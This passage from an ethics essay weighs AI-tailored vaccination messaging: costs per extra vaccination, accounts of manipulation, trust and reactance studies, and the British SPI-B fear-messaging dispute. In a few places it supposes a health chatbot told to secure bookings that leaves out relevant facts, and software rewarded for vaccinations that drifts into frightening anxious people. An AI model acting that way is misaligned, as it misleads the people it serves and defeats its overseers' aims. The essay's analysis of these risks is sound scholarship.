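| Tailoring lowers uptake by 0.2 points | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| One death averted per 200 vaccinations | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| One death averted per 20,000 vaccinations | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

When the reminder's effect rises from 0.1 points to 3, the number of deaths averted rises from 1.5 to 16, but tailoring still accounts for only one of them. A department that credited its tailored campaign with all 16 would be claiming 15 that a plain text would have averted anyway. In practice the two effects may rise and fall together, since people who are ready to act may respond better to any message, but the benefit of tailoring is still only the deaths it averts beyond those a plain text would avert.

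The total also makes an expensive programme look cheap. If a contractor charged a dollar to profile each person, the profiling would cost $500 for each of the 2,000 vaccinations it produced, but only about $83 when divided among all 12,000. The $500 is more than the roughly $430 in payments per extra vaccination in the Swedish trial, which did not require anyone's purchase records.

A deadlier disease strengthens the case for tailoring. If every 200 vaccinations averted one death, the extra 0.2 points, or 2,000 people, would save ten lives, which could justify a good deal of intrusion. But a Saturday clinic that brought in as many people would save as many lives. The emergency makes every effective method more valuable, so it does not by itself show that the city needs the most intrusive one.

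The number of deaths averted also depends on who gets vaccinated. If the extra 2,000 were mostly people over 75, tailoring could avert more deaths than the reminder does, despite its smaller effect on uptake. The department could pursue that advantage by targeting older people, which requires knowing only their ages.

The department has to weigh the one death averted against what it does to everyone on the list. It would profile a million people to get 2,000 more of them vaccinated, or 500 people for each extra vaccination. Glaeser compares frightening messages to a tax that raises no revenue, because people who do not change their behaviour still have to live with the fear. Most of the million would be in that position. There may also be wider harms. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that researchers should ask whether automated persuasion damages trust in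 the organizations that use it, as well as whether it changes minds. If news of the profiling cut the effect of the city's next reminder from 1 point to 0.8, the city would lose as many vaccinations as the profiling had gained.

### The cost of holding back

Caution can also do harm, which these calculations can obscure. If tailoring does add 0.2 points, a city that refuses to use it lets one person die who could have lived, or ten if the disease is deadlier. The Nuffield Council argues that a policy of doing nothing also rests on value judgements and needs a justification.

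The same question arose in a dispute about trans fat bans, which Allen and Selgelid discuss. Resnik argued that bans might be unnecessary because education and food labels might work as well. Wilson and Dawson replied that people would very probably die while the authorities waited to find out whether those alternatives worked. Allen and Selgelid classify these deaths as forgone benefits, which do not count under the necessity condition. But they agree that anyone who wants to delay an effective measure should have to justify the delay.

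Childress and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who favour the more coercive measure. Those people need a good-faith belief, backed by reasons, that it is necessary, but they need not try every alternative first. Allen and Selgelid doubt that either side should carry the whole burden, because someone who says a milder measure would work just as well is also making a factual claim. In the city's case, the contractor should therefore produce evidence that its profiles raise vaccination, and critics who prefer a declared-data message should produce evidence for that message. Neither side currently has a trial showing that AI tailoring raises vaccination more than a plain reminder does.

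A gain as small as 0.2 points would be hard to confirm. If about 13% of people who got the reminder were vaccinated, the city would need roughly 440,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting the gain, and together the groups would include nearly everyone on its list. Under the starting assumptions, withholding tailoring from one group would mean 880 fewer vaccinations and about half a death. With the deadlier disease it would mean more than four deaths, and a department might reasonably refuse to wait for a result if the method were otherwise harmless. A declared-data message is close to harmless in that sense, but an inferred-profile message is not, because the city would have to profile hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge just to learn whether the method works.

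Supporters of state persuasion can also point out that the public already hears persuasive claims against official health advice. The Nuffield Council cites the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in Britain, when inaccurate and poor reporting reduced public confidence in the vaccine and seriously damaged health. People who spread such claims can use a frightening story without anyone's permission, and a health department that sends only a clinic's address does nothing to answer it.

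This is a good reason for the department to answer quickly, in plain language and with true stories of its own, but a much weaker reason for secret profiling. If the driver hears from a colleague that the vaccine causes infertility, the department can publish what the trials found, and the chatbot can explain it when he asks. If the department relied on his inferred profile instead, it would send him the text about the father, and he would still believe the rumour.

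## Persuasion, manipulation and the autonomy of the recipient

If the text message about the father who brought the virus home manipulates the driver, the city cannot defend it merely by saying that governments may persuade people. The message may be entirely true, and the driver is free to delete it, so any wrong must lie in how it influences his decision.

### What autonomy is

Autonomy is the capacity to make one's own choices, both large and everyday. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe two conditions for it. An autonomous person can think a decision through and act on it, and can endorse the values and reasons behind it as their own. This does not require cold reasoning or constant self-examination. If somebody asked the driver why he got vaccinated, he would only need to give a rough account of his reasons and stand by them. Autonomy also does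 not require freedom from influence, which nobody has. Susser and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's description of an autonomous person as "part author" of his own life.

Medical ethics applies a similar idea to consent. In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) argue that patients autonomously authorize a treatment only if they act intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control, so complying with a doctor's proposal is not enough. The care worker who got vaccinated so that her manager would stop asking may not have met this standard. A department therefore cannot tell from uptake figures alone whether it has respected people's autonomy.

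### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Susser and colleagues distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so evening shifts will earn the team more commission. This is rational persuasion, because she gives her staff reasons that they can weigh and reject. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option. People who give in to a threat still know what is happening and why they gave in, but people she manipulates might not, because manipulation interferes with how they reach the decision.

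Philosophers disagree about which kinds of interference count as manipulation. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a bias or a fear, and manipulation is more worrying the more closely it targets the individual, but the definition requires only that the influence be hidden. Suppose your friends know that you love martinis but worry about your weight. They hear that you plan to spend the evening drinking, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide not to drink. Even if the articles are accurate and you approve of the decision, Susser and colleagues say your friends have manipulated you, because they steered you without your knowledge. Your friends would not have manipulated you if they had openly tempted you with a martini.

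This definition leaves out a lot of what people ordinarily call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the examples of guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, where the target often knows exactly what the other person wants.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. On this definition, manipulation need not be hidden, and it comes in degrees, with subliminal advertising as an extreme case. Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice. Susser and colleagues object that the word brings in a value judgement about how much reflection one person owes another. It does, but a health department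 has to make that judgement whenever it puts a story or a photograph in a message.

Noggle (1996) observes in *Manipulative Actions* that people who would never assault or rob anyone often manipulate their friends and families. His definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, starts from ideals for our mental states: beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with unfounded suspicion. On this account, frightening people about a dangerous virus is not manipulative if the fear is proportionate to the danger. Noggle judges proportion by the influencer's own standards, so an official who sincerely overestimates the danger would not be manipulating anyone. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard.

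An older account places manipulation between rational persuasion, which puts no pressure on people, and coercion, which they cannot reasonably resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count such in-between cases as manipulation, even though the pressure is open. Sunstein also quotes Faden and Beauchamp's definition of psychological manipulation, which covers successful influence through "mental processes other than those involved in understanding".

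### Four messages from a health department

The closest published discussion of the city's problem is *Ethical Considerations for Digitally Targeted Public Health Interventions* (2020), a short editorial from the first months of COVID-19. Susser asks whether health officials should use the targeting tools that help misinformation spread. He points out that people value making their own decisions even when they decide badly, and argues that personalized messages raise especially serious concerns about manipulation. He would let officials override autonomy to prevent very grave harm, such as suicide, but only as an exception. He says officials who use targeting should make it easy for recipients to see who sent the message, why they received it, where to find out more and how to opt out.

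The editorial does not work out which tailored messages are manipulative, and the answer differs a good deal between the following four:

- A model scores a woman as anxious, so the department texts her that 40 people of her age in the city went onto ventilators last week. Calmer people get the clinic's opening hours.
- The department finds a man's baby granddaughter in the birth register and asks him to get vaccinated for her sake.
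- A woman whose first language is Portuguese gets the standard reminder in Portuguese.
- A chatbot answers only the questions people ask, but its instructions are to secure a booking.

The table applies the four accounts to these messages and shows when each message would count as manipulation.

| Message | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Faulty mental states | Pressure, or influence without understanding |
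|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact for an anxious reader | If she cannot tell why she got it | If the wording frightens more than it informs | If her fear exceeds the risk | If fear moves her and understanding does not |
| Appeal to a grandchild | If the text conceals that it is about her | If guilt crowds out thought | If the vaccine would not protect her | If he feels unable to refuse |
| Translation | No | No | No | No |
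| Chatbot told to secure a booking | If people take it for a neutral service | If it leaves out what they need to weigh | If its omissions mislead | If it keeps pressing them to book |

The anxious woman's text is accurate, but she cannot judge her own risk from it. If the city has 200,000 people her age, 40 of them is one in 5,000. Sunstein discusses a similar case, in which officials warn that a person's risk of death will "triple" when it would rise from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. He considers the warning mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves enough lives. If the department gave the woman both numbers, she could judge her risk, and Sunstein's objection would largely disappear. The objection from hidden influence would remain, because she would still not know that the department had picked the fact to suit her anxiety.

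For Noggle, much depends on how worried she already was. If she thought people her age were safe, the text could bring her fear closer to the real danger. But if she was already lying awake over the virus, the text would push her fear further out of proportion. A model that selects people who respond to frightening facts is likely to pick many who are already too frightened.

On the hidden-influence account, the text to the grandfather is not manipulative if it names the child, because he can see what the department knows and what it is trying to do. If the text refers vaguely to "the little ones in your family", he may take the phrase for a coincidence, and the text is then manipulative. This has the odd result that the department could avoid the charge of manipulation by being more intrusive. The idea of a spectrum fits this case better, because a man might find it hard to refuse a public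 authority that knows his granddaughter's name. Still, the child may be a good reason to get vaccinated. If she is too young for the vaccine and his dose would make him less likely to infect her, his worry is well founded. If nobody knows whether his dose would protect her, the text makes him feel responsible for something he may be unable to prevent.

The translation is not manipulative under any of the accounts, because it helps the woman understand the message. She may also feel warmer towards a message in her own language, which is not a reason to get vaccinated, but many harmless influences work partly on feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of dressing well for an interview. If the department had guessed her language from her surname, the guess might have been wrong or unwelcome, but it would not have made the reminder manipulative.

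Whether the chatbot's influence is hidden depends largely on what people assume about it. Susser and colleagues argue that graphic warnings on cigarette packets are not hidden influence, because smokers can easily guess that health officials want them to quit. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings to get smokers to drink instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated. Similarly, people who know that the health department runs the chatbot will expect it to favour the vaccine, but those who find it under the heading "Your health questions answered" may not.

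The instruction to secure a booking could also affect the chatbot's answers. Suppose the driver had the virus last month and asks whether he can wait until after the holidays. Waiting might carry little risk for him, but the chatbot may list only the reasons not to wait, all of them true, and leave him with a false impression. Its rule of answering only what people ask makes that impression harder to correct, because he cannot ask about a consideration he has never heard of.

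The ride company Uber is a useful comparison for how hard the chatbot may press people. When drivers tried to log off, Uber has sent them messages saying that demand was high and urging them to keep earning. Susser and colleagues conclude that these messages pressure drivers but do not manipulate them, since they are neither hidden nor closely targeted, but would worry if the company secretly timed them to when a driver's bills were due. Faden and Beauchamp's spectrum leaves more room to object to the messages Uber sent openly, and to a chatbot that offers an appointment after every answer.

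### Is tailoring to inferred traits manipulative?

The case against the inferred-profile message can be put as an argument:

1. People who receive such a message cannot see how the sender is trying to influence them.
2. The sender deliberately chooses the message for its effect on people with a certain trait.
3. Deliberately influencing people in a way they cannot see is manipulative.
4. So tailoring messages to inferred traits is manipulative.

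Defenders of tailoring can dispute the first premise by pointing out that doctors and friends also adapt what they say. A good doctor talks differently to a nervous patient without announcing it, and since everybody expects this, the influence is not really hidden. The comparison shows that adapting a message to someone is not manipulative in itself. But a patient knows roughly what his doctor knows about him, because he told her most of it, and he can ask why she brought something up. The driver does not know that a contractor has combined his purchase records with his benefits file. Susser and colleagues add that companies can compare his data with patterns across a whole population, which may reveal weaknesses he has not noticed.

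The department also differs from a doctor in its reach and its power. One person can get to know and influence only so many people, whereas software has almost no such limit. Scale multiplies the harm of an unfair message, though it does not by itself make a message manipulative. State power affects what people are entitled to expect. Sunstein argues that everybody understands what advertisers and political campaigns are after, so people tolerate tricks from them that they should not have to accept from a government. The driver also cannot choose another health department the way he can change doctors.

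One objection to the second premise is that no message is neutral. Whether the department puts the clinic's address first or the number of people in hospital, its choice will influence some readers, so on this view it may as well choose what works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to shove a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, the department cannot justify every deliberate use of influence by pointing out that some influence is unavoidable. It could choose facts based on what a person needs to know to make the decision, rather than on what would move them most, though its choice would still influence people.

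A harder objection to the third premise is that a true and relevant message may respect someone's judgement however the sender came to choose it. The driver can check the facts, think them over and reject them. Susser and colleagues reply that a manipulator can also use the truth, as the friends with the calorie articles did. They also find it plausible that the state of Minnesota manipulated its citizens when it told them that 90% of residents paid their taxes, if the purpose of the message was hidden. Sunstein disagrees about such messages because what most people do can be sensible to consider, so an official who truthfully reports it leaves people able to deliberate.

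Sunstein seems right about at least some tailored messages. Suppose the contractor infers from the driver's records that he works on weekdays, and the department sends him the clinic's Saturday hours. He does not know why he got that text, but it does not exploit a weakness, and it helps him with a real problem. He may have a serious complaint about privacy. Susser argues that people share information in a particular setting and for particular purposes, and that it is not free for other uses just because it exists. But it would be a stretch to say that the department manipulated the driver by telling him when the clinic was open.

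The third premise is therefore too broad. A better version draws on the philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, who suggests that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. If each text had to explain why the recipient got it, the Saturday text could say, "Our records suggest that you work on weekdays," and the driver would still know when to go. The other text would have to say, "We chose this story because our data suggest that you are anxious and close to your family," and would probably lose much of its force.

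A department could test this by sending texts with and without the explanation to random groups. If the explanation weakened a text's effect, that might only mean that people were angry to learn of the profiling. A text that still worked could also be manipulative, because open pressure can be manipulative too. But the narrower argument identifies what is troubling in the text about the father without condemning every message that relies on an inference.

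Susser and colleagues and Sunstein both hold that manipulation has to be intentional, which complicates cases where software chooses the message. A system that tries out thousands of messages and keeps the ones that work may settle on frightening stories for anxious people without anyone having planned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses, including that manipulation does not require intention and that only something similar to manipulation has taken place. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the sender disregards whether a message gives people real reasons. His approach suits the city best, because officials who reward a system for vaccinations can foresee that it may find unfair ways to get them, and failing to check should not excuse them.

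### What this means for the three designs

The opt-in chatbot can meet all four standards, though starting a conversation does not mean agreeing to everything the program might do. The driver should know that the health department runs the chatbot and wants him to get vaccinated. The department should also change the chatbot's instructions so that it aims to answer him fully and offer an appointment if he wants one. Telling him he could reasonably wait would then count as a success, even if the department loses a booking.

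A message based on declared data is usually easy to defend, because the driver can see how it follows from what he told the department, and it bears directly on his decision. But declared data can also be misused. Susser and colleagues describe someone who wins an argument by quietly mentioning something their partner still feels guilty about. The partner may have confided the guilt openly, but not for that purpose. If the driver had written on the form that he worried about his daughter's asthma, the department could tell him what the virus does to children with asthma and whether his vaccination would protect her. It should not take advantage of his being easier to sway by sending him a story about a dead child. The source of the information matters less here than whether the department uses it to answer his worry or to exploit it.

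The inferred-profile message about the father is manipulative on the hidden-influence account, and probably on Faden and Beauchamp's if it moves the driver by fear without telling him anything new. Sunstein's and Noggle's accounts are more permissive, because a true story that matches a real risk can make people think and make their fear more proportionate to the danger. But the department would struggle to defend the message this way, because it chose the story for the driver's anxiety, not because he had underestimated the risk. If it believed that people in general were underestimating the danger to their families, it could send the story to everyone.

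### Whether weak influence can wrong someone

The benefit of tailoring appears to be small, so the worry about manipulation may seem overblown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Robert Arrington and Michael Phillips think critics of advertising exaggerate its power. Someone could say the same of a text that raises vaccination by a fifth of a percentage point, since almost everyone who reads it does what they would have done anyway.

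A small average effect can hide a strong influence on the people whose decisions changed. In a city of a million, a gain of 0.2 percentage points could mean that the text decided the matter for 2,000 people and made no difference to the rest, or that it won over 5,000 and put off 3,000.

Manipulation need not change what a person decides. Susser and colleagues call it a "success concept", meaning that nobody has manipulated you unless the attempt affected how you made your decision. The driver might have got vaccinated anyway for the sake of his job, but now does so out of a fear that the department stirred up. People care about making their own choices as well as about how those choices turn out. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better.

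That leaves the people who glanced at the text and forgot it. Susser and colleagues judge the practice rather than its result, so a strategy that could reasonably be expected to manipulate people is a cause for concern even when it fails, much as a pickpocket does wrong by reaching into an empty pocket. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and a department can do that even if its message has no effect. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If that right is privacy, the city has wronged everybody it profiled, including those who never opened the message. The people who were unaffected would have no complaint only if the wrong lay entirely in harm. Few philosophers accept that view, since it would also excuse any manipulation that did its victims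 good.

A failed attempt at manipulation is presumably a smaller wrong than a successful one, and even a successful one can be justified. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, separates the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it may be justified. Most philosophers would let an interrogator trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. According to Susser's editorial, manipulation may also be justified in public health, and officials should judge each case by how severe the health risk is and how far they can reduce the ethical harms. The editorial's examples of health risks include pandemic misinformation and poor diets.

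However, the interrogator's excuse depends on the trick being likely to work and on having no better way to find the bomb. A health department with a weak method does not have this excuse. If the text about the father has less effect, it manipulates fewer people, but it also can't save as many lives, and milder methods can more easily save the same number.

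## Trust in health authorities and how persuasion can damage it

A tailored text can anger many people even if it persuades few. Suppose a newspaper reports that a contractor scored the delivery driver as anxious, and that the city therefore sent him a story about a father who brought the virus home. People who never received that text would learn how their health department had chosen it, and some of them might ignore the department's next message, even a plain reminder about a different disease.

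### Trust and trustworthiness

People trust a health department when they rely on what it tells them without checking. The department is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, which depends on its competence and honesty. The driver may trust the department completely until he reads the newspaper, although it stopped deserving some of that trust when it hired the contractor. An honest department can also be distrusted because of what its predecessors did. Surveys measure only trust, so a campaign that raises the survey figure helps people only if the department deserves their trust.

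People can also trust a message without trusting the institution behind it, or do what a message asks while doubting it. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports two British experiments that compared persuasive messages with balanced ones, which gave both risks and benefits and admitted uncertainty. Readers rated the persuasive message about nuclear power less trustworthy than the balanced one, but those who read it voiced stronger support for nuclear power, so an authority that considered only support would have chosen the less trusted message.

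The experiment on COVID-19 vaccines found no such trade-off. Readers trusted the two messages about equally, and their intentions to get vaccinated did not differ. In both experiments, people who started out negative or neutral about the subject found the balanced message more trustworthy. Reminders mostly don't work on these people, so a department has some reason to write balanced messages for them even if vaccinations don't increase at first.

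### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read vague reassurance about a vaccine, while others read a clear account of its good or bad features. Clear information about the drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

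In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls the hesitancy that follows from openness "reason-based". An authority can answer someone who hesitates over a known side effect, for example by explaining how rare the effect is. The experiment by Sudharsanan's team supports this, because putting a tiny risk in context raised people's intentions to get vaccinated. Petersen also argues, plausibly, that openness secures the trust an authority will need in the next crisis, but a survey experiment cannot show how people will behave years later.

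Software that learns from bookings would handle this trade-off badly, because it would count the bookings lost to an honest sentence about side effects but not the trust that the sentence earned. It would tend to drop the sentence unless the department required it.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested what happens when an overconfident claim turns out to be wrong. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group read that it was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Both groups then read that the best research put its effectiveness nearer 40%.

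The confident announcement had no advantage at first. Both groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated. After the correction, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but each measure fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had heard the confident version. The participants were mostly women, averaged 35 years old and already had little trust in the government's handling of the epidemic. They also only imagined the week between announcement and correction, so the experiment measured a first reaction and did not measure how long the damage lasts.

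Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing. People are not always good judges of why their views changed, and some may have given a reason because it sounded respectable. Still, the answers suggest that a campaign can make people more sceptical of vaccines it did not cover.

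But voicing more doubt doesn't necessarily earn more trust. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its wording on vaccines. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which even subtle changes of this kind affected how people saw both vaccines and the authorities. The researchers regard the doubt in the new wording as unwarranted and think it undermines trust. Inventing doubt is as misleading as hiding it, whereas Batteux's representative admitted uncertainty that really existed. Robert Böhm, who led the research, recommends that authorities communicating uncertainty also explain the overall state of the research and give clear advice on what to do, according to LISAvienna, a life sciences organization in Vienna.

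### Forceful language and reactance

The way an authority phrases a request can also put people off. Psychologists call the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom "reactance". People told that they "must" stay at home may want to go out partly because of that word.

The largest test of this during COVID-19 was *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), with 25,718 people in 89 countries. Between April and September 2020, one group read an article on distancing that used shame, pressure and words such as "should" and "must". A second group read an article that gave the same basic information but acknowledged how hard distancing was, explained why it worked and stressed the reader's own choices. A third group read no article. The researchers then asked how much the recommendations made people want to do the opposite or resist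 being influenced.

The forceful article did not make people more defiant. Defiance averaged 2.79 on a seven-point scale both in the group that read it and in the group that read nothing. The gentler article lowered it slightly, to 2.54. Neither article changed how much people intended to keep their distance, in the following week or over six months. Most participants were already distancing and had seen many messages about it, so one more article could have little effect.

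The effect of pressure may depend on timing. Among 1,981 people who took part within a month of their country's restrictions, those who read the forceful article scored 0.42 points higher on defiance than those who read nothing, and 0.74 points higher than those who read the gentler version. Intentions still did not differ. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the group was small and came from few countries, but the result fits the idea that people react most strongly to pressure when it is new. Health departments are also most tempted to apply pressure in the first weeks of an epidemic.

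Research on other health topics finds a similar pattern. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies with 10,658 participants. As Petrova (2026) explains in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, forceful language made readers feel that their freedom was under threat. This feeling went with anger and counterarguments, and people who reacted this way were less persuaded. The link between this reaction and being less persuaded was consistent but fairly weak. Results varied widely between studies, and the number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted.

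A second meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), found that forceful language increased anger (*r* = 0.21) and that angrier people were less persuaded (*r* = −0.23). Multiplying the two gives a small effect of forceful language on persuasion through anger, about −0.05. Even that may overstate the effect, because people who already disliked the advice were probably both angrier and harder to persuade, whatever the wording.

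Instructions don't always annoy people. The "claim your dose today" text worked well at UCLA Health, where it went to previously vaccinated patients, many of whom were happy to get the dose. The same words might annoy someone who had refused the vaccine for months.

Tailoring could therefore reduce reactance, for instance by sending gentler wording to people who have told the department that they dislike pressure. But these studies varied the wording, and the driver would object to the profile used to tailor his text, which more polite wording would not address.

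### How people judge AI outreach

People may also think less of an organization for using AI to contact them or for openly trying to change their minds. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied these two reactions separately. In early 2026, they asked 1,800 adults in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and planned to contact people. The descriptions differed in whether a human or a chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

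The table shows how much each feature changed people's ratings on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | Chatbot instead of human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Wish to avoid future contact | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
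| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | no clear effect / −0.23 | no clear effect / no clear effect |

Persuasion mainly made people feel that their freedom was threatened, as reactance theory predicts. People seem to have objected to the chatbot because they thought a machine should not do this job. They were still about as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human. Many people could therefore use a health department's chatbot and think less of the department for using one.

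Unexpectedly, using a chatbot in Britain worsened people's view of the organization more when the aim was to inform (about 0.63 points) than when it was to persuade (0.33), presumably because persuasion had already lowered their opinion. In the United States the two figures were closer, and the difference could be due to chance. A health department cannot assume that people will accept a chatbot just because it only answers questions.

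It is unclear how much of this applies to an epidemic. Every participant pictured a campaign from the opposing side on an issue they cared about deeply. That is similar to the position of someone who has firmly refused the vaccine, but the driver has only put it off and has no side to defend. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the reaction against persuasion to be weaker when people have less at stake, but they think the reaction against AI is more likely to carry over because it depends less on how important the issue is. On the other hand, people expect a health department to give advice about vaccines, and many already ask AI about their health. The participants also judged a description without talking to the chatbot, and a useful answer about side effects might have changed their minds.

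Older evidence suggests that some of the reaction against AI does carry over to vaccine messages. In *Working with AI to persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared ten of the best messages from GPT-3, a 2020 language model far weaker than current ones, with ten from the CDC. In one experiment, 852 Americans who did not know who had written the messages thought GPT-3's had stronger arguments. In another, 1,496 people rated their trust in doctors at 3.98 out of 5, the CDC at 3.77 and AI at 3.10, and they liked messages less when a label named AI as the source.

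Trust in AI may have risen since then, and trust in the CDC may have changed. The experiment also didn't test messages that a health authority issues under its own name while disclosing that it used AI to write them, which is the case that matters most for the city. Readers might judge such a message by the department's reputation, or they might wonder why the department's staff didn't write it themselves.

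### The British advice to raise the perceived threat

Britain had a dispute about persuasion and trust early in the COVID-19 pandemic. SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists, advised the government through its scientific advisory committee, SAGE. On 22 March 2020, with deaths rising, the group set out ways to get more people to keep their distance. It noted that many people still did not feel personally threatened, perhaps because the death rate in their age group was low. It advised that "the perceived level of personal threat needs to be increased" among the complacent, through "hard-hitting emotional messaging", according to the copy in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Evaluation of options for increasing social distancing* (2023).

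Government campaigns that followed included close-up pictures of patients on ventilators and the line "don't let a coffee cost a life". Critics saw a direct connection. Dodsworth, Ahearne and colleagues argue in *The three Rs of Fear Messaging in a Global Pandemic* that SPI-B supported frightening the public, against psychological research and established practice in disaster planning. Cost of Living's *A socio-historical take on fear messaging* recounts that some psychologists complained to the British Psychological Society that colleagues had helped the government use covert techniques that could cause lasting psychological harm. Gavin Morgan, a member of SPI-B, agreed with part of the criticism. "Using fear as a means of control is not ethical," he said in a newspaper report that The Trumpet reprinted as *Use of fear to control behaviour in Covid crisis was ‘totalitarian’*.

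Other members of the group rejected the charge. Reicher, Drury and colleagues (2023) maintain in *The UK government's attempt to frighten people into covid protective behaviours* that the campaign went against the scientific advice. The published version of the advice paper, the UK government's *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures* (2020), partly supports them. It lists nine broad ways to change behaviour, including education and incentives, and adds that behaviour changes most when interventions work at many levels at once. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) blames much of the messaging, and the failure to support people who had to isolate, on "nudge" thinking inside government. On this account, ministers adopted the parts of behavioural science that treated the public as the problem.

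The critics are right that saying the perceived threat "needs to be increased" is more than a neutral entry in a list of options. *behavioural science at its worst* (2024), a critic's blog post, adds that there is no record of Reicher, Drury and their two co-authors objecting to the passage at the time. But advisers do not control what a government does with one paragraph of a paper, and the passage does not mention ventilators, shame or coffee. It could also have led to a campaign that told people accurately how dangerous the virus was to them, which would not have been manipulative by Noggle's standard.

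The two sides also argue about whether fear works. The blog post quotes the defenders as saying that frightening people is generally ineffective, but according to the post, most research shows the opposite. Experiments on frightening health messages tend to find some effect on intentions and behaviour, so the defenders' claim looks too strong. Dodsworth and colleagues' appeal to the psychological literature has the same problem. The ethical criticism does not depend on fear being ineffective, because a method can change behaviour and still be wrong or damage trust.

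Nobody knows how the campaign affected trust. The government showed it to the whole country at once, so there was no comparable group of Britons who had not seen it. Trust in the government also depended on the death toll, the lockdowns and reports of officials breaking their own rules. The messages themselves also had several faults. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, told the Inquiry that government messaging did not help people keep up with changing rules, according to The Independent. Anyone who blames a later fall in trust or vaccination on the frightening posters has to separate their effect from these other influences.

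The dispute does show how advice on influencing the public looks to the public later. The SPI-B paper carried a notice that officials should not share it outside government and SAGE. Once it was public, critics could use a single sentence from it to attack every poster. The contractor's instructions to the city would look worse if they became public, because they would specify which residents were to get the frightening story and why.

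AI tailoring would also let a government follow the SPI-B advice more precisely than it could in 2020. A poster meant for complacent people also frightens those who are already afraid to leave the house, whereas a tailored text message could go only to people who underestimate their risk. To find them, the government could ask people how dangerous they think the virus is and then correct those who are wrong. If it guessed their views from their shopping instead, it would avoid frightening some anxious people but give everyone a new reason to distrust it.

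### A break-even rule for two emergencies

A department that gains vaccinations today at the expense of trust may lose more of them in the next epidemic. Suppose the city faces two emergencies of equal size, one after the other. Let *g* be the gain from tailoring in the first, in percentage points, *p* the chance that it causes a backlash, and *L* the fall in uptake in the second emergency if it does. The expected later loss is *p* × *L*, so tailoring loses overall if

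*g* < *p* × *L*, or equivalently *L* > *g*/*p*.

If tailoring gains 0.2 points and has a 10% chance of causing a backlash, on average it loses more vaccinations than it gains when the later fall is above 2 points. In the city, the gain is 2,000 vaccinations. A fall of 2 points would mean 20,000 fewer vaccinations, and a 10% chance of that is an expected loss of 2,000, which equals the gain. The table gives the break-even fall for other values.

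| Chance of a backlash | Gain of 0.1 points | Gain of 0.2 points | Gain of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 points | 20 points | 100 points |
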